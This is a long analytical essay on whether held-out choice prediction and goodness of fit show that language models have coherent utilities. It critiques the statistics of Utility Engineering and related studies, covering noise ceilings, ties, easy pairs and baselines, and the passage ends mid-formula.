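# Goodness of fit and held-out choice prediction as evidence that language models have coherent utilities

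## Preferences, utilities and the fitted choice model

Assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude are large language models, programs that answer questions by continuing text. Researchers have recently begun to study the preferences of these models with a method from psychology and economics. They write many descriptions of possible states of the world, each about a sentence long and called an *outcome*, and repeatedly ask the model which of two it would prefer. A statistical program then assigns each outcome a number, its *fitted utility*, with higher numbers for the outcomes the model tends to pick. These numbers often also predict choices that were not used in the fitting, and many researchers conclude from this that the model has coherent utilities or, more boldly, coherent values.

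*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, presents the best-known version of the argument. The researchers had 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, choose between outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The fitted utilities predicted more than 90% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, and predictions were more accurate for capable models than for weak ones. Mazeika and colleagues take a good fit to indicate that "the preferences are coherent, and reflect an underlying order" over the outcomes.

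Mazeika and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that "value systems emerge in LLMs [large language models] in a meaningful sense". The February 2025 version ended by referring to "genuine internal utilities". They dropped the word "genuine" from the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, but added the claim that these models have "meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense". *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue for nontechnical readers, describes AI systems as having "implicit, structured worldviews that influence their decision-making". These statements claim much more than an order among answers, and a measure of fit does not support them all equally.

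*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same reasoning. It fits scores to a random nine-tenths of its data, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this 50 times to judge how well the scores capture "underlying value structure".

### Coherence in the technical sense

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Here x ≻ y means that the chooser prefers x to y, and x ~ y means that the chooser is indifferent between them. Preferences are *complete* if every pair of outcomes x and y satisfies x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ~ y. They are *transitive* if x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z, and the same holds for indifference. An *ordinal utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when x ≻ y.

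Complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of outcomes always have a utility function, and one can build it by counting. Each outcome's score is the number of outcomes on the list, including itself, that the chooser ranks no higher than it. If a chooser prefers $5,000 to a horse and a horse to a coffee mug, the money scores 3, the horse 2 and the mug 1. Completeness ensures that the chooser ranks every pair, and transitivity ensures that preferred outcomes score higher. If x ≻ y, every outcome ranked no higher than y is also ranked no higher than x, and x's count also includes x itself, which y's does not. Tied outcomes get equal scores.

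No utility function can represent preferences that form a cycle. If the same chooser preferred the mug to the money, U(money) would have to exceed U(horse), U(horse) exceed U(mug), and U(mug) exceed U(money), which is impossible for any three numbers. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, states the theorem that, on a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if the chooser has preferences of this well-behaved kind.

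The numbers in an ordinal utility show only the order of preference. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 900, 2 and −5, so they don't measure how much better the horse is than the mug. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory*, a philosophical account of the subject, reserves the name "ordinal utility theory" for choosers who know everything relevant and face no uncertainty. Utilities that also rank gambles must meet further conditions, which Mazeika and colleagues test separately.

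Having a utility function therefore requires less than the phrase suggests, but it does rule out some patterns of choice. With three outcomes and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise choice, and six of them are rankings. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and a chooser who tossed a coin for each one would almost certainly produce a cycle. However, the theorem places no condition on where the ranking comes from. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise this point against Mazeika and colleagues in *Incoherent Values?*, noting that for many philosophers such representations "come cheap".

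### Noise, and two formulas for it

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, because it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software draws one of them. The same question may get "A" nine times and "B" once. A strict ordinal utility doesn't allow for this, since one stray answer contradicts x ≻ y, and stray answers across thousands of pairs will eventually produce cycles. But one stray answer in twenty is a poor reason to abandon a ranking. The usual remedy is a *random utility model*, in which each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This allows the answers to vary even if the underlying ranking is stable.

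*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the method to questions about schooling, traces the idea to Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927 and mentions Bradley and Terry's related model of 1952. Researchers now use both on language models.

Mazeika and colleagues use the *Thurstonian model*. Here the utility of an outcome x is a draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μx and variance σx². The chooser picks x over y when the draw for x is the larger, which is to say when the difference between the two draws is above zero. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Hence:

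P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Suppose the horse has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the mug has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the chooser picks the horse with probability Φ(0.8), about 79%. Doubling both standard deviations brings this down to Φ(0.4), about 66%. The horse stays the favourite, though. Whatever the variances, the outcome with the higher mean has the better than even chance. Some researchers give every outcome the same variance, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies as the classical form of the model.

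The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each outcome a single score θ and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = e^(θx) / (e^(θx) + e^(θy))

The log-odds of choosing x over y are θx − θy. If x scores 1.5 and y scores 0.4, the difference is 1.1, so the odds are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, and the chooser picks x about 75% of the time.

Both are *scalar choice models*, meaning that they predict a choice from one score per option. This limits the patterns of choice they can fit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. If x beats y three times in four, and y beats z three times in four, the log-odds are about 1.1 for each pair. The log-odds for x over z must then be about 2.2, so x must beat z nine times in ten. If the chooser instead picked x over z only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three rates. The same arithmetic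 lets a fitted model predict the choice for a pair that was not in the data used to fit it.

Fitting a choice model also changes what the utility numbers mean. Under ordinal utility, the size of the gap between horse and mug is arbitrary, but a fitted model estimates it from the noise in the answers, so steadier answers give a wider gap. Interpreting that steadiness as strength of preference requires a further argument.

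### From prompts to fitted utilities

*Utility Engineering* describes two options to the model as "observations about the state of the world" and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The prompt then lists options A and B, and the model must reply with a single letter. This format, called *forced choice*, does not allow answers such as "neither" or "it depends".

Mazeika and colleagues present every pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. They draw ten answers in each order, 20 per pair, at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities without altering them. If a model picks the kayak over the horse in nine of ten answers when the kayak comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second, the choice frequency is 16 in 20, or 80%. A model that answered "A" all 20 times would score 50%, the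 same as an indifferent model, and Mazeika and colleagues defend treating it as indifferent.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. They start with a random set of pairs in which each outcome is compared with two others, and fit the Thurstonian model to the answers. They then add pairs in batches of 500, refitting after each batch. For these batches they look for pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, because those answers should be the most informative. The final model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, fitted so that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as possible.

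Mazeika and colleagues test the fit on other pairs, which they draw at random, so the test includes many lopsided comparisons of the sort the adaptive search tends to skip. For each pair, they predict that the language model will more often choose the outcome with the higher mean. The *held-out accuracy* is the share of pairs for which this prediction is correct.

Studies follow the same logic but differ in the details. For instance, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of sampling replies. It fixes every variance at 1 and makes 12,500 adaptive comparisons among 500 items, pairing each item with five others in each of five rounds.

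### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a model has coherent utilities can mean at least three things, and a good fit is much better evidence for some of them than for others.

*The structure claim* is that the choices have a one-dimensional structure, in which one position per outcome, plus noise, accounts for how the language model chooses. Success on unseen pairs is direct evidence for this, but it is not conclusive, because a choice model can predict most choices correctly and still be systematically wrong about the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the repeated choices of seven open-weight models and argue that a mixture of several consistent orderings often describes the choices better than a single ordering does. Neither their argument nor the structure claim requires assumptions about the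 language models' inner workings. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* such orderings produced their answers.

*The content claim* is that this structure reflects what the outcomes are. If a chooser always took the longer of two sentences, fitted utilities could predict its choices perfectly, ties aside, with character count as the utility function, but the chooser would have no view on horses or asteroids. Real cases will be less crude, but the forced-choice prompt leaves plenty of room for them. Its wording does not make clear whether choosing an outcome would bring it about or only mean welcoming the news. It also does not specify what background the model should assume. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this second ambiguity as a limitation, giving the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured and so assigns comparatively low utility to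 the observation that "cancer has been cured". Ajayi and colleagues would identify the content of a preference by checking whether it extends to new cases, such as a version of the outcome with more of whatever made it attractive.

*The guidance claim* is that the model has values that guide what it does when it gives advice, writes code or carries out a task. This claim matters most for safety, but the data support it least directly, because the model only answers "A" or "B" during the procedure. In a similar, older dispute, many decision theorists treat representation theorems, which derive a utility function from well-behaved preferences, as an account of what an agent's utilities are. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems cannot provide such an account. Conversely, a poor fit would not refute the guidance claim, because plenty of people would fail a test of transitivity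 and still act on their values every day.

Mazeika and colleagues support the guidance claim with both fit and the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. They count how often the answer is the option with the highest fitted utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is more cautious about fit and uses held-out accuracy only as a "sanity check" on its fitted rankings. It then gives the model a task framed as a competition, tells the model that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if its entry wins, and compares the model's work for outcomes it ranks high with its work for those it ranks low.

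## What held-out accuracy counts

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's held-out accuracy was 92.0%, the percentage of held-out pairs of outcomes for which the fitted utilities correctly predicted the model's choice. Each prediction counts as either right or wrong. The score depends on how orderly the model's choices are, which pairs the researchers test, and how consistently the model answers them.

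### From twenty answers to one label

Mazeika and colleagues turn the 20 answers for each pair into a single label according to whether the choice frequency is above or below one half. If GPT-4o picks the kayak over the horse in 16 of the 20 answers, the label is "kayak", and it would be the same if GPT-4o picked the kayak 11 times or all 20. A held-out pair counts as correct if the label matches the outcome with the higher fitted mean.

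This discards much of the information. A fit that gives the kayak a 51% chance of winning scores the same as one that gives it 99%, although the observed frequency was 80%. The fitted variances do not directly affect the score, because only the order of the means matters.

Twenty answers can also split ten to ten. The fitted means are almost never equal, so the fit predicts a winner for a pair that has none. Researchers could drop such pairs, count them as errors, give half credit for them, or let the software assign them to one side arbitrarily. Mazeika and colleagues do not say in the paper which rule they used, so a reader would have to check their released code. Ties need not be rare. A model that chose each answer at random with equal probability would split ten to ten on about 18% of pairs, and a model that always answered "A" would do so on every pair.

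The paper doesn't give the number of held-out pairs, which determines how precise the score is. The code in *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, a programming tutorial that rebuilds the method, caps the test set at 1,000 pairs. A score of 92% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 independent pairs, and over 5 points with 100.

### Trials, pairs and outcomes

"Held-out" can refer to three quite different things, and the difference matters for what a high score means.

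If researchers fit the utilities to 19 of the 20 answers for every pair and predicted the twentieth, they would only test whether the language model gives the same answer when asked about the same pair again. A list of each pair's usual winner would predict the missing answers just as well, and a chooser who consistently preferred the mug to the money, the money to the horse and the horse to the mug would pass.

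Holding out whole pairs is a harder test. If the kayak and the horse were never compared in the training data, a list of past winners can't predict the choice between them. The prediction has to come from how each fared against other outcomes, which works only if the choices have some common order. Mazeika and colleagues hold out pairs, and so does the tutorial. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* holds out a random tenth of all contests between values. If the same two values are compared in several contests, some of the test contests will repeat a pairing already used in the fit.

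Both outcomes in a held-out pair also appear in the pairs used for fitting. The 8,965 fitting pairs in *Utility Engineering* cover 500 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 36 pairs on average. In the tutorial, which compares 200 gambles, each gamble appears in about 150 fitting pairs.

The third option is to hold out whole outcomes, for example by removing every pair that contains the horse and then predicting the choices in those pairs. This doesn't work with the usual fitted utilities, because the horse's utility is a free parameter that only comparisons involving the horse can determine. Without those comparisons, it stays at its starting value in the fitting program. A held-out accuracy of 92% therefore doesn't measure how well the utilities predict choices about outcomes that weren't on the researchers' list.

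Predicting choices about new outcomes requires a rule that computes a utility from the outcome itself. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes* that could serve as such a rule. These are simple formulas that estimate the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the language model's internal activity while it processes the text. The probes' test accuracy was near chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters and approached the ordinary fit's accuracy for one with 70 billion. But Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether the test pairs contained outcomes that were missing from the probes' training data, so this may be another test on familiar outcomes.

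The same doubt applies to the claim in the paper's abstract that retraining a model on the preferences of a citizens' assembly "generalizes to new scenarios". Mazeika and colleagues simulated the assembly with a language model and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match its votes. Agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the 12,746 questions compared pairs drawn from only 373 outcomes, and four-fifths of the questions went into training, where the average outcome appeared about 55 times. Unless the researchers also split the outcomes between training and test, which they do not mention doing, the test questions were mostly new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen in training.

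### Easy pairs and close pairs

It takes very little knowledge of a model's utilities to predict that it will prefer $500,000 to an asteroid strike, and much more to predict its choice between a kayak and a cloud storage account. A small error in the fitted means can reverse the order of two options with similar utilities, but it will not rank the asteroid strike above the money.

A fit can reach high held-out accuracy even if it can order only the easy pairs. Suppose that a chooser has a strict ranking of 500 outcomes and always follows it. A fit sorts the outcomes correctly into five grades of 100, from the top hundred to the bottom hundred, but orders them at random within each grade. Two outcomes drawn at random share a grade about 20% of the time. The fit gets half of these pairs right and all the others, so its accuracy is 90%. With ten grades of 50 outcomes, it would reach 95%. Both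 fits would still get only half of the pairs within a grade right.

A utility function about as fine as school marks would therefore be expected to score around 90% on random pairs. That is also the best possible score when predicting a chooser who had only five grades and answered at random within them. Held-out accuracy on random pairs cannot distinguish these two cases, though breaking accuracy down by the size of the utility gap would help.

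The way researchers select pairs matters because it determines the mix. The adaptive search in *Utility Engineering* favours pairs with close fitted means. A new pair qualifies if its difference in fitted means is in the lowest 10% and the number of comparisons its outcomes have had is in the lowest 20%. The program draws each batch at random from the qualifying pairs. If too few qualify, it loosens both thresholds by a factor of 1.5, and if there are still too few, it fills the batch with random pairs. With 500 outcomes, the program repeats this process for 17 rounds.

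If this search had chosen the test pairs instead of random sampling, the score would have been lower, because most of the easy pairs would be missing. The February 2025 version of the paper left this possibility open, but the NeurIPS version rules it out. The search still affects the score indirectly, because comparing close pairs helps the fit order neighbours correctly. Mazeika and colleagues report that the search gives higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of questions. It is a sensible way to estimate utilities and doesn't inflate the result.

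The procedure also has an optional last step, which adds *pseudolabels*. The program finds pairs that the language model was not asked about but for which the fitted model predicts a winner with high confidence. It adds these predictions to the data as though they were answers, then fits the utilities again. The paper does not say whether the main results used this step. Pseudolabels contain no new information about the language model. They will tend to push apart outcomes that the fit had already separated, and they can make an early mistake harder to correct.

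Adding pseudolabelled pairs only to the fitting data should change accuracy on real held-out answers little, but adding them to the test data would badly inflate the score, because the fit would be scored against its own predictions. A fit that got 90% of 8,965 real pairs right would score over 98% if 50,000 pseudolabelled pairs were added to the total. Mazeika and colleagues describe comparing the utilities with the language model's own preference distributions, so there is no reason to think that pseudolabelled pairs entered the test data.

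### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect fit mispredicts some choices when the chooser is noisy. Suppose a language model picks its favourite 95% of the time on half of all pairs, and 60% of the time on the other half. A predictor does best by naming the favourite every time. It will then be right on 95% of single answers in the first group and 60% in the second, or 77.5% overall. This upper limit on accuracy is called the *noise ceiling*.

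Held-out accuracy has a higher ceiling when each label is the majority of repeated answers, because random slips tend to cancel out. With 11 answers per pair, the majority almost always goes to the favourite in the 95% group and does so about 75% of the time in the 60% group. The ceiling is therefore about 88%, and with 100 answers per pair it would be about 99%. More answers make the labels more reliable, but the chooser is equally noisy in all these cases.

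With an even number of answers, the score also depends on how researchers count ties. For the same chooser and 20 answers per pair, about 12% of the pairs in the 60% group are tied. A perfect fit would score 88% if ties counted as errors, 91% if they earned half credit, and 93% if the researchers dropped them.

Mazeika and colleagues say that collecting more than 20 answers per pair has little effect on the fitted utilities. This supports using 20 to estimate the utilities, but held-out accuracy could still change with more answers, because they can correct the labels of close pairs in the test set even when the utilities stay the same.

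Mazeika and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, but they do report a related measure, *average confidence*. This is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over all pairs. If these shares were the true choice rates, the average would equal the ceiling for single answers. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%. Chance inflates this a little, because 20 answers rarely split evenly even when the chooser is indifferent. A simulated chooser that answered at random had an average confidence of 58.7%.

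An average confidence of about 90% does not determine the ceiling for majority labels. If GPT-4o chose its favourite 90% of the time on every pair, the majority of 20 answers would almost never be wrong, and the ceiling would be close to 100%. If it instead chose the same outcome all 20 times on four-fifths of the pairs and answered "A" every time on the rest, the average would still be 90%, but a fifth of the pairs would be exact ties, and with half credit for ties the ceiling would be 90%. So a score of 92.0% might be near the ceiling, or it might be several points below it, with real structure left unexplained. The ceiling is even harder to infer if the average includes the close pairs that the adaptive search selected, because GPT-4o is probably more decisive on the random pairs in the test.

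Researchers could estimate how noisy the labels are, with little extra work, by asking the held-out questions a second time and measuring how often the two sets of majority labels agree. This agreement rate would be somewhat lower than the highest accuracy a fit could reach, since both sets contain errors. But if a fit matched the labels as often as the two sets matched each other, little besides noise would be left to explain.

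### Reported accuracies

*How AI Systems Think About Education* reports an accuracy of 92.79%, almost identical to GPT-4o's figure, but apparently measured on the same data used to fit the utilities. Its author, Daniel Autenrieth, wrote 144 classroom scenarios and asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, about all 10,296 possible pairs, ten times each. The fitted utilities agreed with the majority label on 9,554 pairs. Autenrieth describes no held-out set, and the percentage is calculated over all 10,296 pairs. This probably makes little difference. If the fit has a mean and a variance for each scenario, there are about 36 pairs for every fitted number, which leaves little room to fit noise.

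Ties matter more here. GPT-5.1 split its answers five to five on 1,018 pairs, and the fit made only 742 errors in total, so ties can't all have counted as errors. Autenrieth does not say how ties were scored. If the software assigned each tie to one side arbitrarily, ties would account for about 509 of the errors, and the fit would be right on 97.5% of the pairs that had a winner. If every tie counted as correct, the fit would be right on 92.0% of those pairs. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of ties. The 1,018 ties are about 10% of the pairs, but a summary of the same data puts the share of pairs with a preference at 82.1%, which would mean nearly 18% were ties.

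Many of the pairs are also easy to predict because Autenrieth wrote the scenarios in threes, with one that embodies a teaching principle, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. If GPT-5.1 always preferred scenarios that embody a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle, someone who knew only each scenario's type could predict about 84% of the model's choices, guessing at random when both scenarios were of the same type.

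*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* has the most detailed results. Before testing whether preferred outcomes motivate better work, Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utilities for seven models in four domains, 28 fits in all. In each domain they held out a random 5% of the pairs, between 459 and 701 pairs, and selected the fitting pairs adaptively from the rest. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each fit predicted, with the models in order of their averages.

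| Model | Average | Policies | Countries | Animals | Religions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 99.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 95.8 | 93.1 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.6 | 88.9 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.4 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 97.6 |
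| All models | 94.4 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 98.6 |

The lowest of the 28 scores is 88.9%, so success on new pairs of familiar outcomes isn't limited to GPT-4o or to the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Small differences within the table mean little, because with 459 test pairs in the policy domain, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

The differences between domains probably depend more on how hard the pairs are to predict than on the models' values. In every domain except policies, each outcome combines a group with a number, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of some religion saved from death. Within a group, the fitted utility almost always rises with the number. The religion outcomes range from one person to 1,000, and the highest-ranked ones all save 1,000 while the lowest-ranked all save one. Many random pairs therefore compare a large number with a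 small one, which makes the models' choices easy to predict. Policy proposals have no such scale, and they have the lowest average accuracy.

Zhou and Ackerman also collected answers at temperature 0, which makes a language model give its most probable answer. They describe this as matching the earlier protocol, although Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1 for most of their experiments. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise choose the kayak 60% of the time chooses it consistently, so most of the sampling noise disappears and the ceiling rises. The remaining variation comes mainly from disagreement between the two presentation orders and from replies that the software can't read, which count as half a vote for each option. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that the newer models are more coherent because their overall average is 94.4% and GPT-4o's is 92.0%.

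### Scale and decisiveness

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models become more capable. Much of their case rests on the finding that, across their 23 models, held-out accuracy correlates at 0.756 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. But average confidence correlates with MMLU even more strongly, at 0.873. More capable models give steadier answers, which raises the noise ceiling and allows higher accuracy even if the underlying preference order is no better.

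The size of this effect depends on how the utilities are spread out. Suppose that the mean utilities follow a bell curve, that all outcomes are equally noisy, and that each label comes from 20 answers, with half credit for ties. If a model picks the outcome with the higher mean utility 60% of the time on average, someone who knew its true ranking would correctly predict about 77% of the labels. At 70% the figure is about 88%, and at 90% it is about 97%. Two models with the same ranking could therefore differ by 20 points because one is noisier. In practice the gap would be wider, since noisy answers also make the utilities harder to estimate.

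Decisiveness can't explain the whole result, though. A model could pick an arbitrary winner for each pair and stick to it every time. Its average confidence would be 100%, but its choices would have no common order, and the fitted utilities would predict new pairs no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that growing confidence alone might reflect "merely random arrangements". The high accuracy of the larger models shows that most of their steady choices fit an order. It is less clear whether the smaller models lack such an order or have one that noise obscures.

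It is reasonable to count consistent answers as part of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing confidence as a sign of completeness, because a model that answers consistently has a preference where a noisier one seems to have none. Average confidence already measures this consistency directly, so if the rise in accuracy came entirely from the rise in confidence, it would not be separate evidence that the preferences had become more transitive.

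The published correlations don't show how much of the link between accuracy and MMLU differences in confidence could statistically account for, because the paper doesn't report how accuracy and confidence correlate across the 23 models. If that correlation is about 0.87, confidence would statistically account for the entire link. If it is much lower, some of the link needs another explanation.

A direct test would be to ask one of the smaller models each question several hundred times instead of 20, which would remove nearly all the sampling noise from its labels. If its accuracy rose towards GPT-4o's, its choices were already orderly and noise had lowered its score. If its accuracy stayed low even on pairs with a clear winner, its choices are less orderly than GPT-4o's.

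## What the fit should be compared with

A high score supports a claim only if the score would probably have been lower had the claim been false. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler criticised their fellow psychologists for often treating a close fit as support for a theory when its parameters could be adjusted to match the data. They argued that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and how plausible those results were beforehand. They could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

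The theory needs a strong test, which *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) describes as one the theory might plausibly have failed. *Utility Engineering* contains a good example in its study of instrumental values. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value a state, such as working hard, according to its chance of leading to a good result, such as a promotion. When they replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit became much worse, which makes the original fit more convincing.

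Held-out accuracy is also a test that fitted utilities can fail, since they would predict only half the choices correctly if the choices had no common order. But few people expected GPT-4o to choose at random between $500,000 and an asteroid strike. The significance of the 92.0% accuracy depends on which other kinds of chooser would have scored lower, and by how much.

### Measuring how easily a theory fits

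Economists ran into this problem when they tested whether shoppers have consistent preferences. Their tests look for contradictions, such as a shopper buying basket A when basket B is cheaper, and later buying B when A is cheaper. Some combinations of prices and budgets allow few contradictions, so almost everyone passes. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, therefore simulated shoppers who spend at random and calculated how often they fail. If only a fifth of these random shoppers fail, a pass by a real shopper is weak evidence of consistent preferences.

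A simple formula combines the success of a theory with how easy that success was. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, studied it for theories that predict a set of possible results and exclude the rest:

m = r − a

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall within the predicted set, and a is the area, the size of that set as a share of all possible observations. The theory that choosers have a strict ranking of three outcomes has an area of 0.75, because six of the eight possible patterns of choice are consistent with a ranking. Even if every chooser fit the theory, m would be only 0.25. With five outcomes, it would be 0.88.

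Selten's measure treats each observation as a hit or a miss. Every language model would probably count as a miss, because none is likely to answer thousands of questions about 500 outcomes without a single cycle. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a measure, *restrictiveness*, that allows for approximate fit. They generate data sets at random, fit the theory to each one, and divide the theory's error by the error of a naive rule that any sensible theory should beat. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is 0 for a theory that fits every data set exactly and 1 for a theory that never improves on the naive rule.

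Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gambles, fits random data quite well with only three parameters, so its excellent fit to real data is less impressive. A model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted most random data badly and real data much better, which suggests that it captures something specific about human play.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to flexibility, which helps the case for fitted utilities. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* has 1,000 parameters and was fitted to 8,965 pairs. If coin tosses had decided the winners of those pairs, I roughly calculate that the fitted means would match only about 60% of the winners. For the 144 classroom scenarios in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, the equivalent figure is about 55%, so overfitting can't explain the paper's accuracy of nearly 93%.

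Restrictiveness concerns data that never occurred. To judge how much of the real data a theory accounts for, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare its improvement over a naive rule with the largest improvement possible. They call this ratio *completeness*. In terms of accuracy it is:

completeness = (fit − naive rule) / (noise ceiling − naive rule)

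They give the example of 55% accuracy, which would be very good for predicting whether a stock will rise but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. In their data, prospect theory was 95% complete, while the best model of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete.

If the naive rule is a coin toss, GPT-4o's score of 92.0% is 84% complete with a noise ceiling of 100%, and 93% complete with a ceiling of 95%. If a rule cruder than the utility model already predicted 85% of the choices, these figures would drop to 47% and 70%. The choice of naive rule therefore causes most of the uncertainty about how to read the score.

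### The objection that utilities come cheap

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that fitting a utility function is much of an achievement, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that one can always fit a utility to a set of pairwise choices. Taken literally, this is false for a fixed list of outcomes, since no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

A utility function can fit any set of choices if we may redescribe the outcomes. Suppose that a chooser takes the mug over the money, the money over the horse and the horse over the mug. We could say that a mug chosen over money is a different outcome from a mug rejected for a horse. The three choices then involve six outcomes, each of which appears only once, and the cycle is gone. Such a utility function is easy to construct but useless for prediction, because every new pair contains two outcomes that have never appeared before.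 Mazeika and colleagues don't redescribe outcomes in this way. In their fit, the kayak has the same mean and variance whatever the alternative.

For a fixed list of outcomes, one can count how many patterns of choice are inconsistent with any ranking. Five outcomes make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns without ties. Only 5! = 120 of them, about 12%, match a strict ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and about one in ten million patterns matches a ranking. With 500 outcomes, the share is roughly one in 10 to the power of 36,419.

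These figures are for perfect rankings, but real choices usually contain some errors. Allowing even one error makes a big difference on a short list. With five outcomes, 600 of the 1,024 patterns agree with some ranking on at least nine of the ten pairs, so a 90% fit to the full set of choices would be almost no evidence of coherence. With ten outcomes, fewer than 2% of the patterns agree with some ranking on 41 or more of the 45 pairs. A good fit is much less likely to occur by chance on a long list like the one in *Utility Engineering*.

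The counting reply answers the claim that any set of choices would have fitted, but not the further demand of Ajayi and colleagues that preferences extend to new cases. Alphabetical order is one of the 120 rankings of five outcomes, and a chooser who followed it would pass every test of transitivity. A utility function may be hard to fit to arbitrary choices but easy to fit to those from any procedure that ranks the outcomes, for whatever reason. Finding out which procedure produced the choices requires comparing the fit with orderly alternatives as well as random ones.

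### Coin flips

A chooser who tosses a coin once for each pair and sticks to the result has an expected held-out accuracy of 50%. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the score would rarely fall outside 47% to 53%. GPT-4o's 92.0% is far too high to be the result of such coin tosses.

The rate of preference cycles can also be compared with chance. Two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise preference among three outcomes are cycles, so coin flips would produce *cyclic triads* 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triads from each model's preferences and found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1% of triads for the largest models. Together with the accuracy figures, this is strong evidence against arbitrary choice.

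However, a low cycle rate adds less evidence to a high held-out accuracy than one might expect. Suppose again that a chooser has only five grades of 100 outcomes each, so that the best possible held-out accuracy is about 90%, and that it settles each pair within a grade by a single coin toss. A cycle can occur only when all three outcomes belong to the same grade. About 4% of triads meet this condition, and a quarter of those will be cyclic, so the overall cycle rate is just under 1%. This chooser would come close to the most capable models on both held-out accuracy and cycle rate, despite having no order among the 100 outcomes in each grade.

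Noise affects cycle rates too. If a chooser has a perfect ranking but picks the higher-ranked outcome in each pair only 90% of the time, 9% of triads will be cyclic when each pair is asked once. A higher cycle rate in a small model, like a lower held-out accuracy, may partly reflect unsteady answers.

*Utility Engineering* reports a random baseline in an appendix, but it is for the stability of the utilities, not for the fit. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions to the models in seven languages, varied the punctuation, framing and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. They then measured how strongly the utilities from different versions correlated. For comparison, they generated random utilities between −3 and 3, which correlate with nothing. The high correlations between versions are evidence that the utilities are stable under rewording, but they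 don't show how well a Thurstonian model would fit the answers of a chooser with no preference order, or with only a crude one.

### Category averages

A natural way to order the outcomes crudely is by category. According to Ajayi and colleagues, the list behind *Utility Engineering* covers 30 categories, including personal finances, global politics and the welfare of AI systems. One could replace each outcome's fitted utility with the average for its category and see how many held-out choices these averages predict. This test doesn't require any new answers from the language model.

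The likely result depends on how much of the variation in utilities lies between categories. If utilities follow a bell curve, a predictor that has a correlation of ρ with them puts a random pair in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

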